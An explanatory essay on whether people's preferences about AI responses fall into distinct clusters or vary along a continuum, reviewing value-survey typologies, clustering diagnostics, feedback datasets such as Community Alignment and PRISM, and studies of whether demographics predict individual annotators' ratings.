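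The example also depends heavily on the questions being independent. Suppose that within each group every pair of questions has a correlation of just 0.1. Someone who gives a high answer to one question then tends to give high answers to others, so high and low answers cancel out less, and the standard deviation of the totals rises from 10 to about 33. We would identify a person's group only about 68% of the time, and adding thousands more questions would hardly help. Answers to real value surveys are correlated, since people who care about tradition also tend to care about following rules. A long questionnaire therefore contains much less information about groups than it would if its questions were independent.

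### Five value classes across Europe

Comparing countries can also miss groups inside every country. If two opposed camps each made up half of every population, all the national averages would be the same and country would explain none of the variance. To find such camps, researchers have to look for latent groups in the answers.

Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt used the European Social Survey, in which respondents read 21 short descriptions of people who each value a particular thing, and rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale. Shalom Schwartz, who designed the questionnaire, arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values opposite. Openness to change is opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-transcendence (concern for others) is opposite self-enhancement (success and power).

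*Within- and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe* (Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt, 2015) finds five classes of people in 29 countries. It uses latent class analysis, a mixture model in which each class has its own probability of giving each answer. As in MaxMin-RLHF, researchers have to choose the number of groups. People in the "Growth" class value both openness and concern for others. The other four classes lie along a line from social focus (concern for others and conservation) to personal focus (openness and self-enhancement), with a strong and a weak version of each.

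Every country contained several of the five classes, and most had some probability of containing all of them. The Growth class was more common in Nordic and Western European countries than in Mediterranean and post-communist ones. In the earlier working paper, which sorted 61,299 people from 33 countries into six classes, a class with an especially strong concern for others made up 36% of the French sample and 4% of the Russian one. All six classes appeared in every country, but some made up only 1 or 2% of a country's population, and some of those people could have been assigned to the wrong class.

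In the working paper, country, age, gender, education, type of settlement and family background together explained only 7 to 16% of the variation in people's probability of belonging to each value class. Developers who grouped people by these attributes would therefore mostly fail to identify the value classes, even if the attributes help predict how people judge text.

Members of the largest class in the working paper, 38% of Europeans, rated all 21 value descriptions much the same. They finished the main interview in 63 minutes on average, compared with 73 for the class with the strongest preferences between values. Magun and colleagues suggest that many of them were making little effort. If so, the class partly reflects how people answer surveys rather than what they value, and a group-wise reward model could similarly treat annotators who click through comparisons as a group with shared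 values. These people may instead really have moderate values. If values follow a bell curve, most people are near the middle, and a mixture model is likely to put a large class there.

### Separate types or slices of a continuum

Rudnev, Magun and Schmidt (2014), in *The Stability of the Value Typology of Europeans*, repeated the analysis on 155,467 people surveyed in 2008, 2010 and 2012. They found five classes each time, and the answer patterns of matching classes correlated at 0.976 to 0.997 across surveys. They conclude that the classification "reflects the natural structure of European societies".

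Because each survey questioned different people, the stability of the classes shows that they are not an accident of one sample, but it doesn't show that people's values fall into separate groups. Adults' heights follow a smooth curve, yet an algorithm that had to divide them into five classes would find nearly the same five every two years, because the distribution of heights stays the same.

The evidence for five classes is also mixed. Researchers often choose the number of classes with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalizes it for extra parameters. In all three surveys, the BIC kept improving beyond five classes, though by less each time. Rudnev and colleagues stopped at five mainly because a likelihood-ratio test, which compares each model with one that has one class fewer, showed no significant improvement from five classes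 to six.

This test gave a different number of clusters on a later round of the same survey. In *Latent Profile Analysis of Human Values*, Schmidt, Seddig et al. (2021) fitted between 3 and 20 clusters to 41,293 people. The BIC kept improving up to 20. The likelihood-ratio test first showed no significant improvement at nine clusters, which pointed to eight, but it showed significant improvements again at 11, 12, 14, 15 and 16. Schmidt et al. chose eight, partly because that number best balanced differences within clusters against differences between them.

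Schmidt and colleagues think they may have found more clusters because they prepared the data differently. Some people rate everything high and others rate everything low. Rudnev and colleagues adjusted for this, but Schmidt and colleagues did not, so some of their clusters partly reflect how people use the scale. Whether to make this adjustment is debatable, but a result that changes from five to eight depending on how the data are prepared is weak evidence for any particular number of types.

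As Schmidt and colleagues went from five clusters to eight, the new clusters were mostly stronger or weaker versions of existing ones, such as "moderately" and "strongly" positive about social values. Once there were six or seven clusters, depending on the algorithm, at least two had profiles with a correlation above 0.9. We would expect this if the algorithm were dividing a continuum more finely. Schmidt and colleagues defend the extra clusters because predictions of people's attitudes kept improving until there were eight or nine clusters, but dividing a continuum more finely would also improve predictions.

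The BIC is also a poor test of whether separate types exist, because the standard latent class model assumes that answers are independent within each class. Classes therefore have to explain all the correlations between answers. If people vary along a continuum, someone who is more traditional than the rest of their class will still tend to give higher answers to every question about tradition. The model can capture this only by splitting the class again. With tens of thousands of respondents, each split can improve the BIC even if there are no separate types. Schmidt and colleagues recommend trying a factor mixture model, which can allow continuous differences within each class.

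Taxometrics, a family of methods that the psychologist Paul Meehl pioneered, tests more directly for categories. One version needs three measures on which the supposed groups differ. We sort people by the first measure, cut them into slices, and calculate the covariance of the other two measures within each slice. If there are two groups, and the measures are unrelated inside each group, the covariance in a slice is

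p(1 − p) × d₂ × d₃

where p is the share of the slice that comes from the first group, and d₂ and d₃ are the gaps between the groups on the other two measures. This is largest where the groups are evenly mixed. With gaps of two standard deviations, the covariance is 1 in an evenly mixed slice and 0.19 in a slice where 95% of people belong to one group. A continuum produces no such peak, and the covariance stays roughly level from slice to slice.

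The method needs measures that separate the groups well. With three single questions from the 100-question example, the peak would be only 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.02, which is easy to miss. If we instead added up the questions into three scales of 33, the groups would differ by about 1.7 standard deviations on each scale and the peak would be about 0.74. Psychologists have mostly used taxometrics to study personality and mental disorders, and have found continua much more often than categories. This is some reason to expect a continuum in values too, though values could be an exception.

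Archetype analysis finds a few extreme patterns of answers and describes each person as a mixture of them, instead of sorting people into classes. *Interpreting value changes across countries using archetypes as anchor points* identifies three archetypes in 20 years of European Social Survey data from 29 countries, one focused on growth, one on the self and one on society. They closely resemble the latent classes, but without separate strong and weak versions. A person with weaker social values is further from the social archetype.

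*Whose Values Support European Institutions?* describes each European as a mixture of extreme archetypes, with most people leaning towards the conservative ones. This is nearly the same structure as PAL's prototypes, and it could also describe separate types if each person were close to a single archetype. As with the latent classes, people close to each archetype live in every member state, and countries differ less from each other than people do within them. If preferences among AI responses have the same structure, developers could learn the archetypes from people in many countries, but they would still have to estimate each person's mixture.

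## Whether feedback on AI responses shows separate clusters

Surveys of general values do not show whether people's judgements of AI responses form groups. Several studies have looked for such groups and found them, but a clustering algorithm finds groups even among people whose judgements vary smoothly. Evidence of separate groups therefore requires clusters that are more distinct than those the same algorithm would find in a population without groups.

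### How to test for clusters

For each person, the silhouette score compares the average distance to the other members of their own cluster (a) with the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster (b).

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Someone deep inside a tight cluster scores close to 1, someone on the border scores about 0, and someone closer to another cluster scores below 0. Researchers average these scores and often choose the number of clusters with the highest average. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) used this method on 115 frequent users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, and got three clusters. These clusters group people by how they write, which may have little to do with what they prefer. The method also can't show that there is only one cluster, because the score can only be calculated with at least two.

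A high silhouette score doesn't prove separation either, and any score means little until we know what a population without groups would score. If we cut a bell curve at its middle, the two halves have an average score of about 0.55. That is within the range Kim and colleagues found for their scripted robot users, although those users could differ in two ways, so a continuum of them should score lower than 0.55. If people vary equally in ten independent ways, splitting them along one of those ways gives a score of only about 0.06. The two real groups in the earlier example with 100 questions scored even lower, at about 0.02.

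Plots are even weaker evidence of clusters. Shashidhar and colleagues trained a model that learned eight numbers for each of 21 workers, then plotted the workers with t-SNE, a method that reduces many dimensions to two or three while keeping near neighbours together. They concluded that some workers were similar enough to group. But t-SNE can produce clumps from random data, and with 21 points a few clumps are likely even if there are no real groups.

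Researchers also commonly check whether the clusters are stable by repeating the clustering on random subsets of people and seeing whether the same people end up together. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings agree. It is 1 when the groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance.

Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a good example of clusters that are stable but not separate. They studied public goods games, in which players repeatedly decide how much of an allowance to pay into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally, so the group does best if everyone pays, but each player does better by keeping their own money. They compared how players' contributions changed over ten rounds, using a distance that treats two players as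 similar if they followed the same pattern at different times. They sorted the players into six clusters, including persistent free riders, consistent cooperators and "switchers" who kept changing their behavior.

Repeating the clustering 100 times, each time on 80% of the players, gave an average adjusted Rand index of 0.861. Yet the clusters explained only 29.5% of the variance in how people played, and the rest was between members of the same cluster. The average silhouette score was 0.13, and 26.9% of players were closer to another cluster than to their own. Two clusters were fairly distinct, with average silhouette scores of 0.47 and 0.48, but two others scored 0.00 and 0.05.

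One of their stability figures is puzzling. Players returned to their original cluster in only 29.9% of the repeats, compared with 16.7% by chance, yet an index of 0.861 implies that most players stayed grouped with the same people. Perhaps the clusters' labels changed between repeats, so players who stayed together appeared to have moved.

We should expect stable clusters even when people vary along a continuum, as with adults' heights. If an algorithm splits 1,000 people from a bell curve into two clusters, it will typically place the cut within about 0.05 standard deviations of the middle, so about 98% of people land on the same side as they would with unlimited data.

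Held-out fit is more informative because it shows what each extra cluster adds. We fit the model with one cluster, then two, then three, and so on, and see how well each version predicts answers we kept out of the fitting. If people belong to three types, the predictions should improve up to three clusters and then level off, or get worse as each cluster has too little data. If people vary along a continuum, the predictions keep improving, by less each time, until the data run short. With noisy data, it is hard to tell whether the improvement shrinks gradually or stops at a particular number of clusters.

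To tell whether clusters are real, we need to compare the results with simulated populations that have none. We can fit a single continuous distribution to people's answers, matching the averages and correlations, and draw the same number of simulated people from it. The simulated people answer the same number of questions as the real ones, with the same amount of random error. Running the same clustering on 100 such populations shows what silhouette scores, stability and held-out fit to expect from a continuum. If the real population has clusters, its results should be clearly better on these measures.

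Even a single bell curve, the simplest continuum, can be divided into a few groups that capture most of its variance. Engineers use this kind of grouping to compress signals by rounding them to a few levels. *Tables and Formulas for Image Coding and Data Compression* (2023) lists the squared error that remains after dividing a bell curve with a variance of 1 into the best possible groups and replacing each value with its group's average. The error is 0.3634 for two groups, 0.1175 for four and 0.0345 for eight, so the groups capture about 64%, 88% and 97% of the variance. The result has long been known to statisticians, and *A note on optimum grouping and the relative discriminating power* (Hung and Kshirsagar, 1984) cites work from 1957 on how much information survives when a bell curve is grouped. A study in which eight clusters account for nearly all the differences between people may therefore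 have found only that people differ along a single line.

### The Community Alignment survey

The largest direct study of what people want from AI responses is the survey that Zhang and colleagues ran alongside the Community Alignment dataset. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the dataset's five countries, matching each country's population on age, gender, education and region. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as how to overcome stage fright or what electronics to buy for a five-year-old niece. Each participant saw a random 20 of them and chose a favourite from four responses to each.

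For 70% of the prompts, the responses differed along one of two dimensions that Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values. Of the four responses to each of these prompts, two leaned towards opposite ends of the dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. Zhang and colleagues chose these dimensions after a pilot study with about 200 people per country, who also described or wrote the responses they would have liked.

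Zhang and colleagues scored each choice as 1 for a secular-rational or self-expression response, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional or survival one, then averaged each person's choices on each dimension. Scores varied widely in every country, and many people fell into each of the four quadrants formed by the two dimensions. But the distribution had a single peak near the balanced response. The distribution was also similar in all five countries, although answers to the World Values Survey differ considerably between countries on these dimensions. They suggest that everyday prompts bring out fewer national differences than questions about God or abortion.

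The single peak is some evidence against opposed camps, but each person's score is based on very few choices. Each participant saw about seven prompts on each of the two dimensions. Zhang and colleagues then excluded every choice of the default response, which people picked 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. That leaves about three choices per dimension for a typical American and four or five for a typical Indian.

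When each person makes only three choices, two camps can easily merge into one peak. Suppose half the population picks the traditional response 50% of the time, the balanced one 30% and the secular one 20%, while the other half does the reverse. If those responses score 0, 0.5 and 1, the camps average 0.35 and 0.65. But the most common score is 0.5, which about 21% of people get. About 20% get the score one step above, another 20% get the score one step below, and fewer get scores further out. If everyone made 30 choices instead, the same two camps would form two clear peaks.

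The wide spread of scores is just as ambiguous. If everyone picked at random among the three remaining responses, the scores would again peak at 0.5, and about 55% of people would fall inside one of the four quadrants instead of on a dividing line. Individual judgements also contain a lot of random variation. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. They preferred the same response 73.9% of the time if they had originally called it much better, and 58.6% if they had called it slightly better. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which a person rated the same answer to the same prompt twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. They were searching for inconsistencies, so the count doesn't show how common such cases are.

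Two averages can hide other kinds of structure. A score of 0.5 could belong to someone who always chooses the balanced response, or to someone who wants traditional advice about marriage and secular advice about schooling. If there were a group of each kind, the two would overlap at the peak. People might also form groups based on the length or amount of detail they prefer, but the survey could hardly reveal this because every response was meant to be two or three sentences long.

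### Value Profiles

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, looked for groups by testing how well they predict individual judgements. They used six datasets:

| Dataset | What the raters judged | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Opinion questions, US | about 10,000 | 731,000 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Hate speech | 864 | 37,000 |
| DICES | Safety of chatbot conversations | 160 | 65,000 |
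| ValuePrism | Moral questions | about 4,500 | 199,000 |
| Habermas-Likert | Opinion questions, UK | 259 | 3,100 |
| PRISM | Chatbot answers | about 1,400 | 8,000 |

Only DICES and PRISM concern AI responses, and PRISM was one of two datasets that were too small to give clear results.

A value profile is a written description of someone's values. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads some of a person's ratings and writes the profile, which might include "High tolerance for offensive language". A smaller model, the decoder, then reads the profile and predicts how that person rated other items.

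To measure how much a profile helps, Sorensen and colleagues trained one decoder with profiles and another with no information about the raters, and tested both on people who were not in the training data. Each prediction gets a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability that the decoder gave to the person's actual rating. The usable information in the profile is the amount by which it lowers the average penalty:

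usable information = average(−log p) without the profile − average(−log p) with the profile

If the decoder gives the actual rating a probability of 50% without the profile and 60% with it, the penalty falls from 0.69 to 0.51, so the usable information is 0.18. The same calculation can measure the usable information in a person's demographics, or in their earlier ratings when these are given to the decoder directly. In the four large datasets, the earlier ratings were the most informative, and profiles written from them kept more than 70% of that information.

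The clustering algorithm describes each cluster with one profile. It starts with 100 randomly chosen profiles as candidates and uses the decoder to predict every item under each one. This gives each rater a total penalty under each profile. To find four clusters, for example, the algorithm picks four profiles and assigns each rater to the one with the lowest penalty. It then tries replacing one of the four with each of the other candidates, keeps the replacement that lowers the overall penalty most, and moves on to the next of the four. It repeats this until no replacement lowers the penalty. Raters don't need to have judged the same items, because the decoder can apply any profile to any item.

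Sorensen and colleagues then trained a decoder on these assignments. They used some of each new rater's ratings to assign the rater to a cluster, and tested the decoder's predictions on the rest. Two clusters kept 60% of the usable information in raters' earlier ratings for DICES and 51% for OpinionQA. Eight clusters did about as well as giving each rater an individual profile. For hate speech and moral judgements, clusters kept at least 20% of the usable information but did much worse than individual profiles.

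In the three large datasets that record demographics, these clusters predicted ratings better than any single demographic grouping with at least as many groups. The OpinionQA clusters largely followed political ideology, which the algorithm had not been given, while the DICES clusters cut across every demographic group.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that most raters in DICES and OpinionQA may belong to one of very few "modes" of agreement. They are more cautious about the datasets that did not form clear groups, where either the raters' differences are harder to categorize or the algorithm missed the best clusters. In ValuePrism, the dataset of moral judgements, they treated each value, right or duty as a separate rater, so the "raters" are not people. The ValuePrism result therefore suggests that thousands of values don't fall into a few kinds, but it is little evidence of whether people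 do.

### A few types or a single scale

The DICES and OpinionQA results look much like those for a bell curve. Two groups capture 60% of the variance in DICES and 51% in OpinionQA, close to the 64% they capture for a bell curve. Eight groups capture nearly all of a bell curve's variance.

Information is not variance, however, so we need to convert one into the other. Suppose each answer is the person's position on a scale plus random error, where the positions have variance S and the errors have variance N. If we know nothing about the person, our prediction errors have a variance of S + N. Knowing their exact position reduces this to N. Knowing only their group reduces it to DS + N, where D is the share of the variance that the groups leave unexplained (0.3634 for two groups). If the model treats its prediction errors as bell-shaped, the average penalty depends on the logarithm of their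 variance. Groups then keep this share of the usable information:

log[(S + N) / (DS + N)] / log[(S + N) / N]

| Groups cut from one bell curve | Variance captured | Information kept if S = N | Information kept if S = 3N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 55% | 47% |
| 4 | 88% | 84% | 78% |
| 8 | 97% | 95% | 93% |

When people differ little compared with the random error, two clusters keep about the same share of the information as of the variance. As people differ more, two clusters keep less of the information. The 60% and 51% that Sorensen and colleagues report are both within the range we would see if people varied along a single scale with no types. If there were two real types, two clusters would keep nearly all the information and extra clusters would add little.

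This comparison is rough because real ratings are categories, and a few dozen ratings don't reveal anyone's exact position. The result also depends on whether clusters are compared with the ratings or with individual profiles. Individual profiles kept just over 70% of the information in the ratings, so two clusters could have kept up to 86% of the information in those profiles for DICES and 73% for OpinionQA. The DICES figure would then be higher than a single scale predicts, so it remains possible that raters fall into distinct types to some extent.

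The cluster descriptions suggest, at least for DICES, that raters fall along a scale of general sensitivity to toxicity. When there are two clusters, one tolerates offensive language and defines toxicity narrowly, while the other reacts strongly to negativity and potential harm. With four clusters, the descriptions also include ideas such as the importance of context and intent, so the raters probably differ in more than sensitivity.

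It may not matter much to a developer whether these groups are distinct types or slices of a scale. If people differ mainly along one line, eight reward models would serve them almost as well as one for each person. But if people vary equally in ten independent ways, halving the population along three of them gives eight groups that capture only about 19% of the variance. Hate speech may be a case where people differ in many ways, since clustering was guaranteed to keep only 20% in that data, though poorly chosen clusters could also explain the low figure.

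### When the responses are too alike

Feedback can show a division between people only if the responses differ on what divides them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some users would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every response is secular, both groups have to choose on other grounds, such as warmth or length, and may well choose alike.

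Groups are harder to tell apart when the responses being compared differ only slightly. Suppose one group gives traditional content a weight of +2 and another gives it −2. When two responses differ by 1 on this trait, 88% of the first group and 12% of the second choose the more traditional response. When they differ by only 0.1, the figures are 55% and 45%, and it takes about 76 times as many comparisons to tell which group a person belongs to.

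To see how alike AI responses are, Zhang and colleagues gave their survey prompts to 21 leading language models. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular-rational, or more focused on self-expression, than the balanced response that participants had seen. It agreed with the researchers' own labels 80–91% of the time. In English, all 21 models gave answers that were almost entirely secular-rational and focused on self-expression. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. Some of the other 59% may have scored lower because they made few choices, which makes their scores noisy, but the models clearly varied much less than the people. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) also found that different models give very similar answers to open-ended questions.

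Developers usually produce the responses for a comparison by temperature sampling, in which a model writes each response independently, picking words at random according to their probabilities. More randomness changes the wording, but Zhang and colleagues found that it didn't reliably change the values expressed. On average, a set of four responses included at least one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one expressing survival values 30% of the time.

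To fix this, they tell a single model to write four responses that represent diverse values, a method they also used to build Community Alignment. They call it negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of response in a set makes similar ones less likely. Although the instruction named no particular values, the share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a survival response to 53%.

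Similar responses could therefore hide clusters in PRISM, but they are less likely to explain a lack of clusters in Community Alignment. Eldagla and colleagues looked for individual differences in both datasets with a reward model that adds a personal part for each user to a shared part. In Community Alignment, removing all personal parts changed held-out accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The personal parts didn't help even for people who had supplied at least 200 comparisons. If users belonged to groups with strongly opposed tastes, the personal parts should have captured those differences even without predefined groups.

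Eldagla and colleagues also checked that their method could find such groups. They took the lists of numbers that represent PRISM's responses, removed any existing preference along one direction, and planted two groups of users with opposite preferences along it. The planted signal was half the size of a typical difference between two responses. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%, so PRISM has enough data per person for the method to detect two groups this strongly opposed. Any real groups could be less opposed, or could disagree about something the numbers represent poorly. The Community Alignment test also used only the English-language comparisons of 200 people, so it can't rule out groups among the many annotators who judged responses in other languages.

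## Whether demographic groups predict individual preferences

Demographic groups could be useful even if people's preferences don't form separate clusters. A developer has no feedback from a new user, but may know their age, gender or country. If people who share these attributes judge responses similarly, a reward model fitted to their comparisons would help predict the new user's preferences before that user gives any feedback.

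A difference between group averages isn't enough to predict an individual's preferences. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from facts about groups. The sociologist W. S. Robinson described it in 1950 using US census data. States with more immigrants had higher literacy, but immigrants were less likely to be literate. This happened because immigrants tended to settle in states where most other people could read.

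A real difference between groups may be little help in predicting one person's answer. Suppose 70% of people over 50 and 60% of younger people call a comment toxic. With 1,000 people in each group, a gap this large would almost never arise by chance. But the best guess for any one person is "toxic" at any age. If the groups are equally large, that guess is right 65% of the time whether or not we know the person's age. A model that predicts probabilities can use 70% or 60% instead of 65%, but this lowers its average log loss by less than 1%.

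### Real groups and shuffled groups

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether demographics improve predictions of how individuals label toxic comments, using 111,780 labels from 5,002 people in the United States. In the baseline, a shared language model reads the comment, and a small layer specific to each annotator then predicts that person's label. A second version adds a layer between the two that everyone in the same demographic group shares, such as all women. A third version keeps the group layers but shuffles people among the groups, leaving the group sizes unchanged. If real groups improve predictions only as much as shuffled ones, any benefit comes from the extra parameters.

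The scores are macro-averaged F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to toxic and non-toxic labels:

| Annotators | No group layer | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Nonbinary | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

None of the differences between models was statistically significant, here or for education and sexual orientation. The nonbinary scores are especially uncertain because that group had only 23 annotators.

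The experiment is a demanding test of demographics because each annotator's own layer was trained on about 17 of their labels. Group membership added nothing noticeable to that much individual data, but it could still be useful for a newcomer. The models also used only one attribute at a time, so they couldn't represent combinations such as young men without a degree. Finally, the comments covered many topics, and Orlikowski and colleagues expect groups to matter more when the text concerns the group itself, since LGBTQ annotators, for example, tend to find homophobic comments more toxic than others do.

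### When a profile works like a name tag

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested combinations of attributes and predictions for new people. They combined five datasets with 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators, all in the United States:

| Task | Texts | Annotators | Labels per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,993 | 261 | 48 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | 50 |
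| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 | 50 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 350 | 104 | about 350 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 41 |

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict each annotator's rating, using the same kind of output layer as a reward model. One version received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

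They then split the data in two ways. In the split by text, the test texts were new, but the training data included other ratings from the same annotators. In the split by annotator, the training data included no ratings from the annotators in the test.

For annotators the model had seen in training, adding demographic attributes improved predictions in all five tasks. Adding the annotator's ID number improved them much more, and a model with both did no better than one with the ID alone. For new annotators, none of these additions noticeably improved on the text-only model. An ID number can't help with someone the model has never seen, but if the model had learned how older women with degrees tend to rate emails, it should have made better predictions for a new annotator from that group.

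This is because the attributes had mostly served to identify individual annotators. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her as reliably as an ID number would. The model can learn that she rates harshly, but it can't infer from this how another woman who fits the description would rate. Orlikowski and colleagues checked this by comparing annotators whose combination of attributes was unique with those who had the most common combinations. The attributes helped most for the unique profiles and gave no consistent or substantial gain for the common ones. If the model had been learning how groups rate, we would expect the opposite, because a common profile supplies more examples.

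Studies have reached different results. In a 2023 study of hate speech by Eve Fleisig, Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein, demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while raters' ID numbers made them worse than using the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that differences in the data or the models may be responsible. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, note that race was an important predictor in that study but gender and education were not. Raters' use of social media, and whether they thought toxic content online was a problem, also helped greatly. The predictive value of each demographic trait therefore has to be assessed separately.

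### Groups that agree among themselves

The best evidence for demographic groups comes from tests of whether their members agree with one another more than with outsiders. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, measure this with a group association index:

index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

An index above 1 means that members of a group agree more with each other than with people outside the group. The significance test shuffles the demographic profiles among raters many times and counts how often a random group gets a result at least as extreme.

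They applied this to two datasets. In DICES-350, 104 people in the United States judged whether 350 chatbot conversations were safe. In D3, 4,309 people from eight world regions judged whether social media posts were offensive. As before, 0 means no more agreement than chance. All the indexes in this table were statistically significant before correction for the number of tests:

| Group | Agreement within | Agreement with others | Index |
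|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Safety: Latina women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Safety: White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Safety: Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |
| Offensiveness: Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 |
| Offensiveness: North America | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 |
| Offensiveness: over-50s in the Chinese cultural sphere | 0.137 | 0.061 | 2.23 |

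In the safety data, age and gender had no significant association by themselves, but some combinations of race and gender did. White men chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Theirs was the only index in the safety data that remained significant after the correction, but it was based on only nine men.

The same 104 raters supplied the ratings for the safety task in *Beyond Demographics*, where demographic attributes didn't help predict new raters' ratings. Both results can be right, because White men's agreement with each other was only 0.045 higher than their agreement with everyone else. That difference can be real but too small to be much use for predicting one man's ratings. The high index for over-50s in the Chinese cultural sphere also comes from dividing one low number by another.

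A group-wise reward model may poorly represent a group whose index is below 1. Asian women agreed with each other less than with people outside the group, so a model fitted to their combined judgements would average over people whose judgements had little in common.

The offensiveness results are stronger evidence that groups predict individual preferences. Six of the eight regions, all except the Indian and Chinese cultural spheres, had significant indexes, ranging from about 1.15 to 1.36. *Beyond Demographics* provides no evidence against this, because all of its annotators lived in one country.

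### Experts for demographic groups

In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier models failed because they used a single network for all annotators. Like MiCRo, their model has a router. Their router uses the text, the annotator's demographics and a vector specific to the annotator to pick two or three small networks, called experts, for each prediction. Annotators with similar backgrounds can therefore share experts.

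Xu and colleagues compared their model with five others. It had the smallest errors for every demographic group on toxicity, and for nearly every group on offensiveness and on ratings of how doctors talk to patients. On politeness, it only tied for best on some attributes, and on safety, the Llama model from *Beyond Demographics* did better. They attribute the safety result to the weak link between demographics and ratings in the safety data.

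These gains don't isolate the effect of demographics, since the model also has a vector for each annotator. In four of the five datasets, 85–92% of the annotators appeared in both the training and test data. A demographic profile can also come close to identifying one person. With occupation included, the 262 offensiveness annotators have 177 different combinations of attributes, or about 1.5 people per combination. The toxicity result is more persuasive because only 40% of annotators overlapped and each combination covered about seven people. A control with shuffled groups, like the one in the 2023 experiment, would show how much of the gain comes from demographics.

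### Politics and other subjects

How much a person's background reveals depends on what they are judging. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much of the variance in people's judgements their recorded attributes explain, after allowing for differences between the texts. Some datasets recorded only demographics, while others also included attitudes or behaviour. These are six of the eleven they examined:

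| Judgement | Variance explained | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | Demographics |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 2.9% | Demographics |
| Sentiment of tweets | 3.6% | Demographics, attitudes |
| Irony in social media posts | 9.1% | Demographics |
| Toxicity of online comments | 10.6% | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour |
| Vote for US president, 2012 | 71.9% | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour |

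The figure for voting probably reflects mostly attitudes and behaviour rather than demographic identity. *Division Does Not Imply Predictability* (Kim and Zilinsky, 2022) predicted just 63.9% of votes correctly from demographic labels alone, using US surveys from between 1952 and 2020. If the two parties' votes and the errors are evenly balanced, this corresponds to explaining about 8% of the variance ((2 × 0.639 − 1)²), which is similar to the figures for irony and toxicity.

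Political affiliation predicts answers to political questions much better than demographics do. In the *Value Profiles* study, clusters that largely followed ideology predicted Americans' opinions better than any comparable demographic grouping. Demographics can substitute for affiliation only in some groups. *Identity isn't everything* (2025) finds that demographics are highly predictive for Black Democrats, whereas predictions for Hispanic Republicans improve when the model is also given information on how strongly people identify with their groups.

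Outside politics, demographics often predict little. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) reports that age, gender, education and job details only weakly predict most attitudes to work, except job satisfaction. *HumT DumT* (2025) finds that PRISM's participants preferred a less human-like tone, with no significant demographic differences. A developer deciding how warm a chatbot should sound would apparently gain little from separate models for men and women.

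### Telling a model to answer as a member of a group

Developers who lack comparisons from a group sometimes ask a language model to judge as a member of that group would. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this on 23 models, using the intimacy, offensiveness and politeness data from *Beyond Demographics*. It compared each model's probabilities for the five possible ratings with the ratings that group members had given.

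Without a demographic prompt, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best. Adding one improved the match with every group for models not yet trained to follow instructions. For instruction-tuned models, the kind chatbots use, it brought ratings closer to those of White people and men, but further from those of Black people, Asian people and women. The harm was greatest for ratings of offensiveness, where the match with Black annotators worsened by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to moving another 30% of the probability one step away from their ratings.

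Occhipinti and colleagues also compared how far each group's average differs from the overall average with how far the prompt moves a model's ratings. These figures are for instruction-tuned models, on a scale where 0.25 equals one point out of five:

| Group and task | Real difference | Change due to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Black people, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White people, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
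| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian people, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

Women rated offensiveness almost exactly as raters did overall, but the models rated comments as more offensive when told to answer as women. When told to answer as Asian people, the models shifted their politeness ratings in the opposite direction from the real difference. Even the largest real difference in the table is only about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale.

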